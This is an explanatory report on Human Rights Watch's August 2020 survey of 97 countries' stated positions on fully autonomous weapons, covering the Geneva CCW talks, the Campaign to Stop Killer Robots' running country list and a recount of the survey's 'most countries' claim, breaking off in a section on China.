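# Human Rights Watch's 2020 survey of 97 countries' positions on killer robots

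## The campaign, the Geneva talks and the running country list, 2012 to early 2020

Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots*, published in August 2020, surveys what each of 97 countries had said in public about autonomous weapons. Thirty of them had called for a ban. Human Rights Watch is a non-governmental organisation that investigates abuses and lobbies governments to end them. Mary Wareham, who researched and wrote the survey, also coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots ("the Campaign"), a coalition lobbying those same governments for a ban. The survey grew out of a list of country positions that the Campaign had been updating since at least March 2016.

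### What counts as a killer robot

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Many warships already carry a weapon with some of this ability, a rapid-fire gun called a close-in weapon system that shoots down incoming missiles. The crew switch it on and set its limits. The gun then fires at anything within those limits, because missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

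Human Rights Watch uses a narrower term, "fully autonomous weapon", for a weapon that selects and engages targets without meaningful human control. The popular name is "killer robot". For example, a drone that a commander sends over a town to find enemy fighters is a fully autonomous weapon if software alone determines who is a fighter and the drone kills that person without anyone checking the choice. An armed drone whose remote crew picks each target does not meet the definition. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which states have never agreed how to define.

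Meaningful human control is the degree of human judgment over the use of force that ban supporters want the law to require. How much judgment that means and when a person must exercise it are in dispute. The class of weapons is also in dispute, so two governments could both call for a ban on killer robots and have different machines in mind. Delegates at the UN talks in 2018 offered nine descriptions of these weapons, according to the Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session* (2018). One was a system that can "select and attack targets without human intervention", which might include the ship's gun. Another was a system that understands "higher level intent" and chooses its own course of action, which would probably have excluded everything then in service. Some delegations thought the subject didn't include existing weapons, while others thought the weapons in question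 already existed.

### The Campaign and the move to Geneva

In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, which Human Rights Watch reads as permitting the development of lethal autonomous weapons. The next year Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign, which wanted a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. By July 2020 the Campaign had 165 member organisations in 65 countries.

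In a statement to the Geneva talks in August 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) introduced itself as a co-founder of the Campaign and Wareham as the Campaign's global coordinator. Its staff also wrote up meetings for the Campaign, including the November 2019 talks, which *Report on Activities* covers (Wareham and Kantack, 2020). Much of the accessible record of who said what in Geneva therefore comes from people who were there to lobby. They took detailed notes and usually linked to the statements, but they also characterized those statements in their own words.

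Governments first debated killer robots on 30 May 2013 at the Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights body. They were discussing a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" by Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Almost two dozen states spoke, and Pakistan became the first country to call for a prohibition. The United Kingdom replied, in effect, that existing law was enough and that it had no plans to support a ban. The United States wanted further discussion in a forum devoted to international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war.

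In November 2013 the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss killer robots, with France as chair. The convention dates from 1980 and came into force in 1983. The *Report to Congress on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), a briefing for US legislators, explains that it is a framework to which states attach protocols on particular kinds of weapon, of which there were five by 2019. One protocol pre-emptively banned blinding lasers, and Pakistan, Egypt, Chile and others have cited it as a precedent for autonomous weapons. A killer robot treaty could become a sixth protocol or stand alone, like the treaties banning antipersonnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which governments negotiated outside the CCW.

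The talks began with three informal meetings, in May 2014 under a French chair and in April 2015 and April 2016 under a German one. In December 2016 the CCW's Review Conference, which normally meets every five years and can set new mandates, set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts to continue the talks. The group met in November 2017, twice in 2018 and twice in 2019. It is open to every country that has joined the CCW. Other countries and non-governmental organisations may attend as observers, as Human Rights Watch and the Campaign did.

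### How one state can stop a treaty

A CCW decision passes only if no state party objects, and a treaty requires several such decisions. The expert group must adopt its report by consensus, so a recommendation that one delegation refuses to accept is dropped from the text. The report then goes to the annual meeting of states parties in November, which sets the group's task for the following year, again by consensus. Drafting begins only if that meeting, or a Review Conference, agrees to a mandate for negotiations, and the finished protocol would also need consensus. A single state can block progress at any of these points, and so far the result has been more talks.

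In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile asked the expert group to recommend a mandate for talks on a binding treaty that would keep the "critical functions" of weapons, selecting and attacking targets, under meaningful human control. A majority of states wanted negotiations to start in 2019, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty*. That majority depended on blocs of states. Acheson (2018), in *New law needed now*, a bulletin from one of the Campaign's member organisations, named the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, the latter made up of about 120 mostly developing countries that issue joint statements at the UN.

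The United States and Russia said they would reject the mandate. Australia, Israel and South Korea joined them in opposing work on any new measure, and all five governments spoke of exploring the weapons' possible benefits. The session ran until 1:15 on a Saturday morning. Delegates finally adopted a report that listed the three countries' proposal among several options, noted the view that "no further legal measures were needed", and recommended ten more days of meetings in 2019 under the existing mandate. *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (Klare 2018), published by the Arms Control Association rather than the Campaign, also attributes the result to the United States and Russia.

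The annual meeting that November cut the talks from ten days to seven. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained in *Handful of Countries* (2018) that Russia alone had pressed for less time and got it. The cut matters less than a treaty, but it shows the effect of the rule more clearly, since no other state appears to have asked for it.

By August 2019 the argument was mainly about wording. The chair's draft included a promise to develop "normative and operational frameworks", which could mean a treaty, a set of political commitments or something weaker. Acheson (2019), in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further*, reported from the first day that the US delegation objected to the phrase because it took it to mean a treaty. Russia tried to strike out references to human control, ethics and morality. When the session closed at 3:08 on the second night, the words "human control"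 had been removed from the report. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, named France, the United Kingdom, Russia and the United States as the loudest objectors to the term. France's objection was odd, since its own defence minister had used the same idea approvingly that year.

In the survey, Human Rights Watch wrote that Russia and the United States had again called a treaty "premature" at this August session. The footnote cites its press release *'Killer Robots': Russia, US Oppose Treaty Negotiations* (2019), which is dated the day before the session opened and quotes objections from the previous March. In a late September dispatch, Human Rights Watch (2019) does report the word being used in August. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia, United States attempt to legitimize killer robots*, written that same week, reports that Russia called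 it "premature" to discuss the weapons' dangers "until they're produced", which is a bolder claim than calling a treaty premature. The two countries' opposition is not in doubt, since both repeated in November 2019 that existing law was sufficient.

Article 8 of the convention offers one way around the veto. A state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of states parties agree, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) by Stop Killer Robots, the Campaign's shortened name by then. A majority is currently 65 countries. Calling a conference is easier than concluding a treaty there, because disarmament negotiators at the UN have traditionally sought consensus whatever the formal rules allow, as Prizeman (2026) notes in a paper for the UN's disarmament office.

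### What the talks produced

The main product of the Geneva talks was a list of ten "possible guiding principles", without legal force, which the expert group agreed on in 2018. They include that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should also consider the risk that terrorists might acquire such weapons. Other principles are that policy should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomy and that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the matter.

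In 2019 the group added an eleventh principle, that "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that use of the weapon complies with international law. Human Rights Watch's survey presented the principle as reflecting agreement on retaining human control, which is generous. Most delegations did want human control retained, but a handful, most vocally the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, had kept those words out of the principle. As it stands, a state that tests a weapon carefully at the design stage and then lets it choose its own targets could argue that it has complied.

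The annual meeting of November 2019 adopted the eleven principles. According to Article 36 (2019), a British member of the Campaign, France and Germany were by then already presenting the principles as a political declaration (a joint statement with no legal force), which they had long preferred to a treaty. The meeting also gave the expert group ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021 to produce consensus recommendations on "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for the Review Conference of December 2021. The Covid-19 pandemic then postponed the 2020 sessions. The Review Conference launched no negotiations.

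### The Campaign's "Country Views" list

The expert group's conclusions did not identify which governments favoured a ban. Its 2018 report attributes positions to "some delegations" and "others". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots named the governments in a document of a few pages that it reissued from time to time, starting no later than *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2016). Each edition listed the countries calling for a ban, with the date of each call, and every country that had spoken on the subject in a multilateral forum. Later editions also listed countries that opposed a treaty. The table gives the counts from the 2016 edition and those of May 2017, April 2018, November 2018, October 2019 and March 2020.

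| Edition | Calling for a ban | Had spoken since 2013 | Listed as treaty opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 9 | 66 | no list |
| May 2017 | 19 | 81 | no list |
| April 2018 | 26 | 85 | no list |
| November 2018 | 28 | 90 | 12 |
| October 2019 | 30 | 93 | 8 |
| March 2020 | 30 | 96 | 8 |

Of the 21 countries that joined the Campaign's list of those supporting a ban after March 2016, all but Namibia did so during a CCW meeting. Five joined at the informal talks in April 2016 and five more at the Review Conference that December. The Campaign attended these meetings and used the list there. In April 2018 it told delegates that the number had risen from 22 to 26 that week, in a statement posted by Human Rights Watch (2018). One of the new countries was China, which the Campaign marked with an asterisk because China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, not their development or production.

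The Campaign listed a country as supporting a ban only if the country had called for one itself. It mentioned the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement in a note and invited their members to speak for themselves. The count of 30 countries is therefore stricter than the "majority" of August 2018, which included the blocs. The note became less precise over time. In 2018 the Campaign quoted the Non-Aligned Movement as wanting "prohibitions and regulations"; by October 2019 it was also describing the movement's 125 members as having continued "to call for a ban". No country ever left the list, and a single statement was enough to stay on it. The figure is therefore a running total of countries that had called for a ban since 2013, and is weak evidence of how firmly each government still held that view in 2020.

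In November 2018 the Campaign listed twelve opponents: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eleven months later Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden were no longer listed, but the Campaign had also changed its test. The twelve were states that "do not support" negotiating a treaty, while the remaining eight had "expressed firm opposition". Under the older wording the four would probably have stayed on the list. Human Rights Watch still recorded in the 2020 survey that German and Swedish officials had not supported treaty negotiations, that Spain had not supported proposals for a ban, and that Belgium had not explicitly proposed new law. In February 2020 Wareham and Kantack reprinted the shorter list under the old heading, so eight names follow the words "approximately a dozen states".

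The count of countries that had spoken also rose for clerical reasons. It went from 93 in October 2019 to 96 in March 2020, although no new country had spoken in that time. The Campaign added Honduras, Luxembourg, North Macedonia and Uganda because of statements made between November 2017 and March 2019. It also left Namibia off the list of speakers but kept it in the ban column. Restoring Namibia brings the total to 97, the number of countries in the survey.

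## What the August 2020 survey recorded

Human Rights Watch published the survey on 10 August 2020, the day the expert group would have opened its first session of the year if not for the pandemic. The 55-page survey opens with a short summary, the key findings and two recommendations to governments. Entries on individual countries take up 47 pages, in alphabetical order from Algeria to Zimbabwe.

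### How Wareham compiled it

Wareham worked from public statements, most of which governments had made at the Human Rights Council's May 2013 debate, at annual sessions of the UN General Assembly or at CCW meetings. Most of the 275 footnotes cite a written text or a UN recording. For some statements, including Namibia's call for a ban in October 2019 and Peru's in December 2016, Wareham cited only notes that Human Rights Watch or the Campaign had taken at the time.

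She also used parliamentary motions, coalition agreements and ministers' letters. Cuba's foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister had written to her personally. They might not have done so for a researcher without a campaign's backing.

A country qualified for an entry if it had publicly set out its views in a multilateral forum. Human Rights Watch cited the Campaign's July 2020 list for the total of 97. Lithuania, Slovakia and Ukraine qualified just by supporting talks, though Wareham noted in each entry that the government had never elaborated its views on the weapons themselves. She didn't state how explicit a country had to be to count as calling for a ban.

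Peru's entry is typical. It begins with the country's December 2016 call for a treaty, gives its reasons (a threat to human rights and the risk of an arms race), and ends with the CCW meetings on killer robots that Peru attended, in 2014 and from 2016 to 2019. For countries outside the 30 that had called for a ban, Wareham used a few stock phrases. Cambodia "has not supported" a ban treaty, Cameroon "has not commented" on one, and the Netherlands "has rejected" one. The entries vary in length, with two sentences for Djibouti and eight for Germany.

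Some entries also cover countries' weapons development. Human Rights Watch wrote that China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States were investing heavily in autonomous weapons, and that Australia and Turkey were also investing in them. Most of these claims have no footnote, unlike the claims about what governments said.

The survey records which countries attended the eight CCW meetings from May 2014 to August 2019. At least one entry is wrong, since the survey lists Zimbabwe as attending none of the meetings, but the CCW Group of Governmental Experts listed it as an observer in 2018.

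### The 97 countries and the 30

Of the 97 countries, 85 had joined the CCW and 12 had not: Botswana, Egypt, Ghana, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Myanmar, Namibia, Nepal, San Marino, Thailand and Zimbabwe. The convention then had 125 states parties. Of the 40 not among the 97, 20 had attended at least one of the eight meetings without ever giving their views, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the other 20 had never attended.

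In the key findings, Human Rights Watch mistakenly wrote that "two-thirds" of the 97 countries were states parties. The correct share is nearly nine-tenths, or 85 countries, which is about two-thirds of the convention's 125 members. Listing Benin among the 20 silent countries also looks like an error, since Benin twice read out a statement calling for a ban in 2018. Benin was speaking for a group of African states, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted a statement Argentina made for the Latin American and Caribbean countries in May 2013 as Argentina's first.

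For each year, the table shows how many countries spoke for the first time, according to the survey, and which countries first called for a ban, according to dates published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

| Year | First spoke on the subject | First called for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 44 | Pakistan |
| 2014 | 8 | Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See |
| 2015 | 15 | Bolivia, Ghana, State of Palestine, Zimbabwe |
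| 2016 | 14 | Algeria, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Venezuela |
| 2017 | 4 | Brazil, Iraq, Uganda |
| 2018 | 8 | Austria, China (use only), Colombia, Djibouti, El Salvador, Morocco |
| 2019 | 4 | Jordan, Namibia |

Nearly half of the 97 countries had spoken about killer robots by the end of 2013, but only Pakistan had called for a ban by then. Many of the others took years to do so. Argentina and Brazil raised concerns at the Human Rights Council in May 2013, but Argentina didn't call for a ban until 2016 and Brazil didn't until 2017.

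Half of the 30 countries are in Latin America, eight are in Africa, five are in Asia or the Middle East, and two, Austria and the Holy See, are in Europe. Of the six countries that Human Rights Watch named as heavy investors, only China is among the 30. Four of the 30 (Egypt, Ghana, Namibia and Zimbabwe) had not joined the CCW and so had no part in its decisions. The other 26 made up about a fifth of its members.

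### The case for a ban

In May 2013, Pakistan wanted to go further than the moratorium proposed by Heyns, the UN rapporteur. Its delegate, Mariam Aftab, argued from experience with drones, which the United States was then using for strikes inside Pakistan. "Once such weapons are in use, it is impossible to stop them," she told the Human Rights Council, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons*. Cuba supported the moratorium at that stage, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, and called for a ban a year later. Other delegations wanted to leave the subject to disarmament forums rather than the Council, according to UN Geneva's (2013) summary of the debate.

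Eight of the 30 countries calling for a ban, beginning with Pakistan, have cited the protocol on blinding lasers, which helps their case by showing that governments can agree to ban a weapon before armies come to depend on it. But that protocol bans one kind of device with one purpose, whereas autonomy comes in degrees and can apply to only some of a weapon's functions. A ban on autonomous weapons would have to define the point at which human control is lost, and some delegates told the CCW Group of Governmental Experts in 2018 that there was no clear line.

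Most of the 30 countries gave a moral reason. Chile called it "unacceptable for a machine to decide who lives and who dies", and Bolivia, Colombia, Cuba and Panama used similar words. If they are right, the machine's accuracy doesn't matter. Other reasons depend on how well the weapons work. Nicaragua doubted that they could tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate (whether the expected harm to civilians was not excessive for the military gain), though better software might one day remove that doubt.

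Several countries were more worried about how the weapons would affect war in general. Iraq, Jordan and Peru expected an arms race. Brazil thought that governments would go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers died, and that better software would make this worse. Ghana said in 2015 that the weapons' proponents evidently believed "they will not be the victims, but that others will".

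The 30 countries that wanted a ban also differed on how broad it should be. Egypt's list of prohibited activities included research, development, testing, transfer and use. Austria, which had said little of substance in 2013, called in April 2018 for a ban on autonomous weapons that are not under meaningful human control. That would permit a good deal of autonomy as long as a person remained in charge. Its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, told the General Assembly in September 2019 that "we cannot allow machines to decide over human life and death". Mexico said that negotiations need not take place in the CCW.

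### Binding rules without a call for a ban

A smaller group wanted new law but, in Human Rights Watch's reading, had not asked for a ban. South Africa had called since April 2018 for a legally binding instrument to regulate the weapons. It considered human control necessary "in the selection of targets to enforce accountability". Sri Lanka proposed a binding framework in October 2019 with meaningful human control as its "central thrust". In 2015, it had warned that the weapons could speed up warfare and destabilise whole regions.

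Luxembourg recommended a political declaration in 2018 as "a first step, and not an end in itself", and in 2019 it called for a treaty that would put states under a "positive obligation" to keep humans in control of force. Liechtenstein, which had never attended a CCW meeting on killer robots, wanted a similar legal guarantee of "a human component" in the decision to use force. Kazakhstan said that a binding measure to "prohibit or regulate" the weapons was obviously needed, and Zambia called for a new treaty in 2017.

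These countries' positions are closer to those of the 30 than the labels suggest. If the law requires meaningful human control over every weapon, then a weapon without it is illegal. Human Rights Watch defined a ban in nearly those terms, as "prohibiting weapons systems that lack meaningful human control". The treaty that Austria, Brazil and Chile, all among the 30, proposed in August 2018 was also about ensuring human control. The two groups still differ in emphasis, and perhaps in scope, since a regulating treaty could set conditions on weapons that have some human control.

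### A political declaration

In 2017, France and Germany proposed that the CCW adopt a political declaration in which governments would affirm that humans should make the final decisions on the use of force and should keep control over autonomous weapons. Codes of conduct, measures to build confidence between states, and a body to monitor the technology could follow. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts reported that some delegations supported the plan. Others saw a declaration only as an interim step towards a treaty, because they doubted that a text without legal force would be enough.

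France told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that it neither had nor intended to acquire robotic weapons able to "fire independently". In April 2019 its defence minister, Florence Parly, rejected a ban but said France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine acting beyond all human control. The two statements are easier to reconcile because France defined the weapons narrowly, as systems with "no human supervision once they are activated". Few armies would want such systems, so a country would give up little by renouncing them.

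Germany's position was more awkward. Its last two coalition agreements had committed the government to work towards a ban on weapons that lack human control, and its foreign minister, Heiko Maas, had called for a ban in September 2018, but its diplomats still did not support treaty negotiations. *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, an article from the European think tank ECFR, gives several reasons, including Germany's wish to keep a common position with France, which was unwilling to support a full ban. Germany was also still working out its own policies on artificial intelligence, and the result was a position "aimed at pleasing everyone".

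Other governments showed the same split between domestic politics and diplomacy in Geneva. Justin Trudeau instructed Canada's foreign minister in December 2019 to advance international efforts to ban killer robots, yet Canadian officials had not supported negotiating a treaty. The Belgian parliament endorsed a ban on their use in 2018, and the Dutch parliament asked in 2019 for a binding instrument on new weapons technologies, including autonomous ones. Finland's coalition platform of June 2019 sought a ban on weapons based on artificial intelligence, and Sweden set up a committee that November to propose ways to achieve "an effective ban". Human Rights Watch recorded these positions but counted none of these countries among the 30 calling for a ban. This is one of the survey's stricter features, and it means the figure of 30 alone does not show how unsettled the question was in several European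 capitals.

### The case against new law

The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, Israel and Australia saw no need for a treaty. The main legal argument was that international humanitarian law already governs every weapon, including those not yet invented. An attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians and not cause disproportionate harm, so using an autonomous weapon that can't meet those standards is unlawful even without a new treaty. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a United States working paper for the Geneva talks, called this body of law "a robust and appropriate framework for the regulation of all weapons".

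The argument depends heavily on legal reviews. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would break international law before they adopt it. According to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, delegates at the 2018 talks wanted states to share more of their practice, because few reviews are public and outsiders can hardly judge their quality. Delegates left open whether a state would have to repeat its review of a weapon that learns each time the weapon changed.

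Countries also disagreed about blame. Speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference in 2013, Pakistan warned of an "accountability gap", in which no one could be held responsible for what a machine had done. Italy, which had not supported a ban, replied in 2018 that no gap exists as long as responsibility can be traced to the people who decided to field the weapon and switch it on. That would settle who is answerable, but it is harder to say whether it is fair to punish an operator for an attack he could not foresee.

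The five governments differed on how much human control they wanted. The United Kingdom insisted in 2017 on human "oversight and authority" over every decision to strike. Russia argued in November 2019 that human control was a subjective notion and irrelevant to the discussion. In May 2013, however, it had warned that the weapons could "significantly undermine" the international legal system's ability to keep even minimal order.

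#### The claim that autonomy could spare civilians

Israel, Australia and the United States argued that autonomous weapons might make war less harmful. Israel said in 2014 that they "might ensure better compliance with the laws of armed conflict" than human soldiers. In a later statement, *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, Israel cited more precise targeting and less risk to civilians. It also maintained that human judgment would always be part of the process, since the weapons would carry out what people had programmed them to do.

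The fullest version is the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), which the US delegation submitted to the Geneva talks that April. It described five ways in which autonomy could reduce harm to civilians:

- Munitions can destroy or disable themselves when they miss or are no longer needed, so that they don't kill someone later.
- Software can search hours of surveillance video and alert commanders to civilians, hospitals or cultural sites.
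- Computer models can predict the damage from a strike in minutes, where the calculation once took hours or days.
- Automated targeting makes weapons more accurate, so that an army needs fewer of them and can use smaller warheads.
- Robots can scout ahead and defensive guns can stop incoming rockets, which gives troops under fire more time to think before they shoot back.

As an example of accuracy, the US delegation cited the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a handful of new laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The example supports the case for precision much better than the case for autonomy, because the aircrew chose the bridge. Similarly, the video software and the damage models advise a person, who makes the decision. A country could ban fully autonomous weapons and keep all of these technologies.

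The CBU-105, an American bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find and strike tanks and armoured vehicles, is closer to the disputed cases. In 2018 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts heard about a similar artillery round, in service for fifteen years, which releases two munitions that scan an area 200 metres across and destroy themselves if they detect no target. The crew choose the area but cannot call off the attack after the release. The presenter argued that the weapon does less damage than an ordinary explosive shell, and two states had found it lawful. A ban that covered this round might lead an army to use something cruder, so the humanitarian argument has real force here. But tanks are fairly easy to recognise and usually have soldiers in them. The argument is much weaker for a weapon that has to distinguish fighters from other people.

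The United States concluded that governments should encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it. It still held this view when the survey came out. In its September statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the US delegation named using the technology for humanitarian and security benefits as one of the main challenges before the talks.

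#### Too early, or the wrong tool

Turkey said in April 2016 that "such weapon systems do not exist" and that the issue was "still hypothetical", so it hesitated to support a general prohibition in advance. Two days later Mexico started from the same premise but argued that a treaty would be preventive precisely because the weapons did not exist yet. The disagreement is over whether it is worse to agree a ban too early, when it might be badly drafted or forbid something useful, or too late, when it would have to take weapons away from armies that already rely on them. According to Human Rights Watch, Turkey was itself producing and using weapons with autonomous functions by 2020. This makes "hypothetical" harder to defend, though not every such weapon is fully autonomous.

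The Netherlands called a ban "inexpedient and unfeasible", mainly because most artificial intelligence comes from civilian developers. It considered weapons that can change their own goals to be illegal already. For other weapons, it accepted that people could exercise meaningful control during programming, before deployment, and need not control the selection and attack of each target. Most supporters of a ban would not call that meaningful human control. India said in 2014 that the phrase "meaningful human control" might itself legitimise autonomous weapons, presumably because a government could declare its own weapons to be under such control and continue to develop or use them.

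### Human Rights Watch's reply and recommendations

Human Rights Watch accepted that political declarations, codes of conduct and greater transparency "have value", but judged them insufficient on their own. It suggested that some of them would be more productive once a treaty was in place. It also considered the CCW's guiding principles an inadequate response, because states had adopted them only to guide their own discussions. In a press release issued with the survey, Human Rights Watch (2020) quoted Wareham calling a ban treaty "the only effective way" to deal with the weapons.

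Human Rights Watch favored a treaty partly because explicit rules could resolve the differing views on human control. But governments would have to settle at least some of those differences to write the rules. It did ask them to start by identifying what determines the kind and extent of control that a weapon needs.

The survey contains no reply to the claim that autonomous weapons could spare civilians, although Wareham quoted versions of it in the entries for Australia, Israel and the United States. A government that objects to the weapons on moral grounds may feel that the claim needs no reply, but it is the most serious argument against the position of a government that objects because a machine can't tell a soldier from a civilian.

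Human Rights Watch made two recommendations to all states. The first was to open negotiations on a new treaty and conclude them swiftly. The treaty should retain meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit weapons that lack it, which combines the position of the 30 countries with that of South Africa, Sri Lanka and Luxembourg. The second, which governments could act on without waiting for talks in Geneva, was to adopt national laws and policies with the same commitment, including prohibitions on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons.

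## How the count was reported in 2020 and how well it holds up

Wareham and Steve Goose, who ran Human Rights Watch's arms division, presented the survey to journalists at an online briefing in August 2020. In the accompanying press release, Human Rights Watch wrote that most of the countries wanted a new treaty to retain human control over the use of force, a claim that does not appear in the survey. Journalists and campaigners repeated it. The survey's entries support the count of 30 countries calling for a ban, give or take a couple. They support "most" only if one treats a statement that the Non-Aligned Movement made on behalf of 19 more countries as those countries' own position.

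### Coverage and use by campaigners

More than 185 outlets in 40 countries and 15 languages covered the survey, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New Human Rights Watch Report*. The most significant coverage was in Germany and the United Kingdom, which the Campaign called "key advocacy targets". The Campaign didn't explain how it counted. Many outlets print the same agency story, so the figure is better evidence of how widely the news spread than of how many journalists read the 55-page report. The South China Morning Post's *Ban ‘killer robots’ with international treaty, says Human Rights Watch* is an Agence France-Presse story, and it repeated that most of the 97 countries wanted a treaty. The German broadcaster DW was more careful, writing of "a growing number of countries" and keeping the caveat that China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons.

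The Campaign also wrote that the survey had "spurred parliamentary questions", but it didn't name one. The most likely one is from Alyn Smith, the Scottish National Party's foreign affairs spokesman, who asked the British Ministry of Defence whether it had assessed the merits of supporting a ban. The minister, Jeremy Quin, replied that the existing legal framework was sufficient, as the UK Defence Journal reported. Neither man mentioned the survey. Another possibility is a question to the European Commission from the same year. Borrell replied for the Commission in *Parliamentary question* that the CCW was the relevant forum.

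On 16 December 2020 Smith introduced a bill that would have banned lethal autonomous weapons, among other things. He told the House of Commons that "30 nations, the UN Secretary-General and, indeed, the Pope" had called for a ban, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Arms (Exports and Remote Warfare)* (2020). The Holy See is one of the 30, so he counted the Pope twice. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN and one of the groups Smith thanked, linked to the survey in its account of the speech.

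Smith could easily have got the number elsewhere. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) had already told the defence secretary in June that 30 states wanted a ban treaty, and politicians had been using the Campaign's running count for at least a year. In September 2019, Thomas Pringle asked the foreign minister whether Ireland would join "the 29 countries" calling for a prohibition, according to the record of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2019). The survey may well have prompted questions, but it didn't introduce the figure to parliaments.

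The day after the survey's release, Peace Movement Aotearoa, which coordinates the Campaign's New Zealand branch, published a statement that repeated the press release's sentence about "most of these countries" almost word for word. The group called the government's stance "disappointingly weak" and complained that ministers had promised a national policy on killer robots in 2013 and never produced one. It contrasted New Zealand's silence on new law with its active part in negotiating the treaties on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. With an election under way, the group urged voters to ask the parties where they stood.

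Researchers at Harvard Law School searched the survey's references for government statements that their own searches had missed. They were preparing *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States’ Views* (Lewis, 2020), which covers what governments had said about the law on algorithms in armed conflict, a wider subject than autonomous weapons. They linked to the original statements where they could and added archived copies.

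Lewis was also more cautious about whose view a statement expresses. The compilation lists the survey under "third-party compilations", which it describes as collections of "purported state views". It lists statements by groups of countries separately from a country's own, noting only that they "may" reflect the country's views. Human Rights Watch should have qualified its claim about "most" in the same way.

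### Did most of the 97 want a new treaty?

Human Rights Watch did not publish a list of the countries it meant by "most", which would have to be at least 49 of the 97. A recount of the survey's entries gives four possible totals, depending on how broadly one interprets each country's statements.

| Countries included | Total | Share of the 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Those that Human Rights Watch listed as calling for a ban | 30 | 31% |
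| Also Kazakhstan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, South Africa, Sri Lanka and Zambia, which asked for binding rules | 36 | 37% |
| Also Indonesia, San Marino and Sierra Leone, which are borderline | 39 | 40% |
| Also the other 19 members of the Non-Aligned Movement | 58 | 60% |

Sierra Leone is a borderline case because it had only "expressed interest" in a binding instrument, in 2015. San Marino wanted new international standards, which don't have to be binding. Indonesia told the General Assembly in October 2019 that there was "an urgent need to pursue a legally binding instrument", but it was speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement.

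A broader count could include six more countries. Croatia and Greece doubted that existing law was enough, and Belgium, the Czech Republic, Ireland and Nepal had shown some interest in regulating or prohibiting the weapons. None of the six had asked for a treaty, and adding them to the 39 would give 45, which is still short of a majority.

That leaves the Non-Aligned Movement's repeated call for a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. There is some reason to credit every member with this call, since governments join such groups partly to speak together. But the call is poor evidence of what six of the 19 governments wanted, because Wareham wrote in the entries for Belarus, Burkina Faso, Cambodia, Iran, Madagascar and the Philippines that they had not supported a ban treaty. These entries don't strictly contradict the group's call, because a country could want some regulation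 without wanting a ban.

Without the six, the total is 52, three more than a majority requires. That majority depends on 13 countries, most of which had never commented on a ban. Libya is one of them. Its only remark in the survey, from October 2019, expressed general concern about the pace of technological development and threats to peace. India is another, though it said in March 2019 that responsibility for developing and deploying the weapons "should rest with the concerned state", which suggests it was not eager for a treaty.

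The press release also used two standards in one sentence. Human Rights Watch left out group statements when it counted the 30 countries calling for a ban, but "most" is very hard to reach without them. Human Rights Watch could accurately have written that 30 countries had called for a ban, at least six more had asked for binding rules, and the Non-Aligned Movement had asked for them as a group. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *CCW Policy Brief November 2020* (2020) came closer. It counted 30 countries calling for prohibitions and "a still larger group" that wanted to retain meaningful human control, and did not say that the larger group wanted a treaty.

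Human Rights Watch also claimed, in both the survey and the press release, that the "vast majority" of the countries regarded human control, judgment or decision-making as critical. Roughly 60 of the 97 entries contain such a statement. Israel had made a similar statement that Wareham didn't include, and other countries may have too, so 60 is probably too low. It is a clear majority, but calling it "vast" is an exaggeration.

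Of the 36 countries that had individually asked for a ban or binding rules, only 32 were parties to the CCW, about a quarter of its 125 parties. The other four, all of which had called for a ban, had no vote there. Forcing a negotiating conference under Article 8 would have required a majority of 63 parties.

### Doubtful cases

#### China

China is the weakest case among the 30, since its April 2018 call for a ban covered only the weapons' use, whereas Human Rights Watch recommended prohibiting their development and production as well. Human Rights Watch also noted that China had not explicitly repeated the call since.

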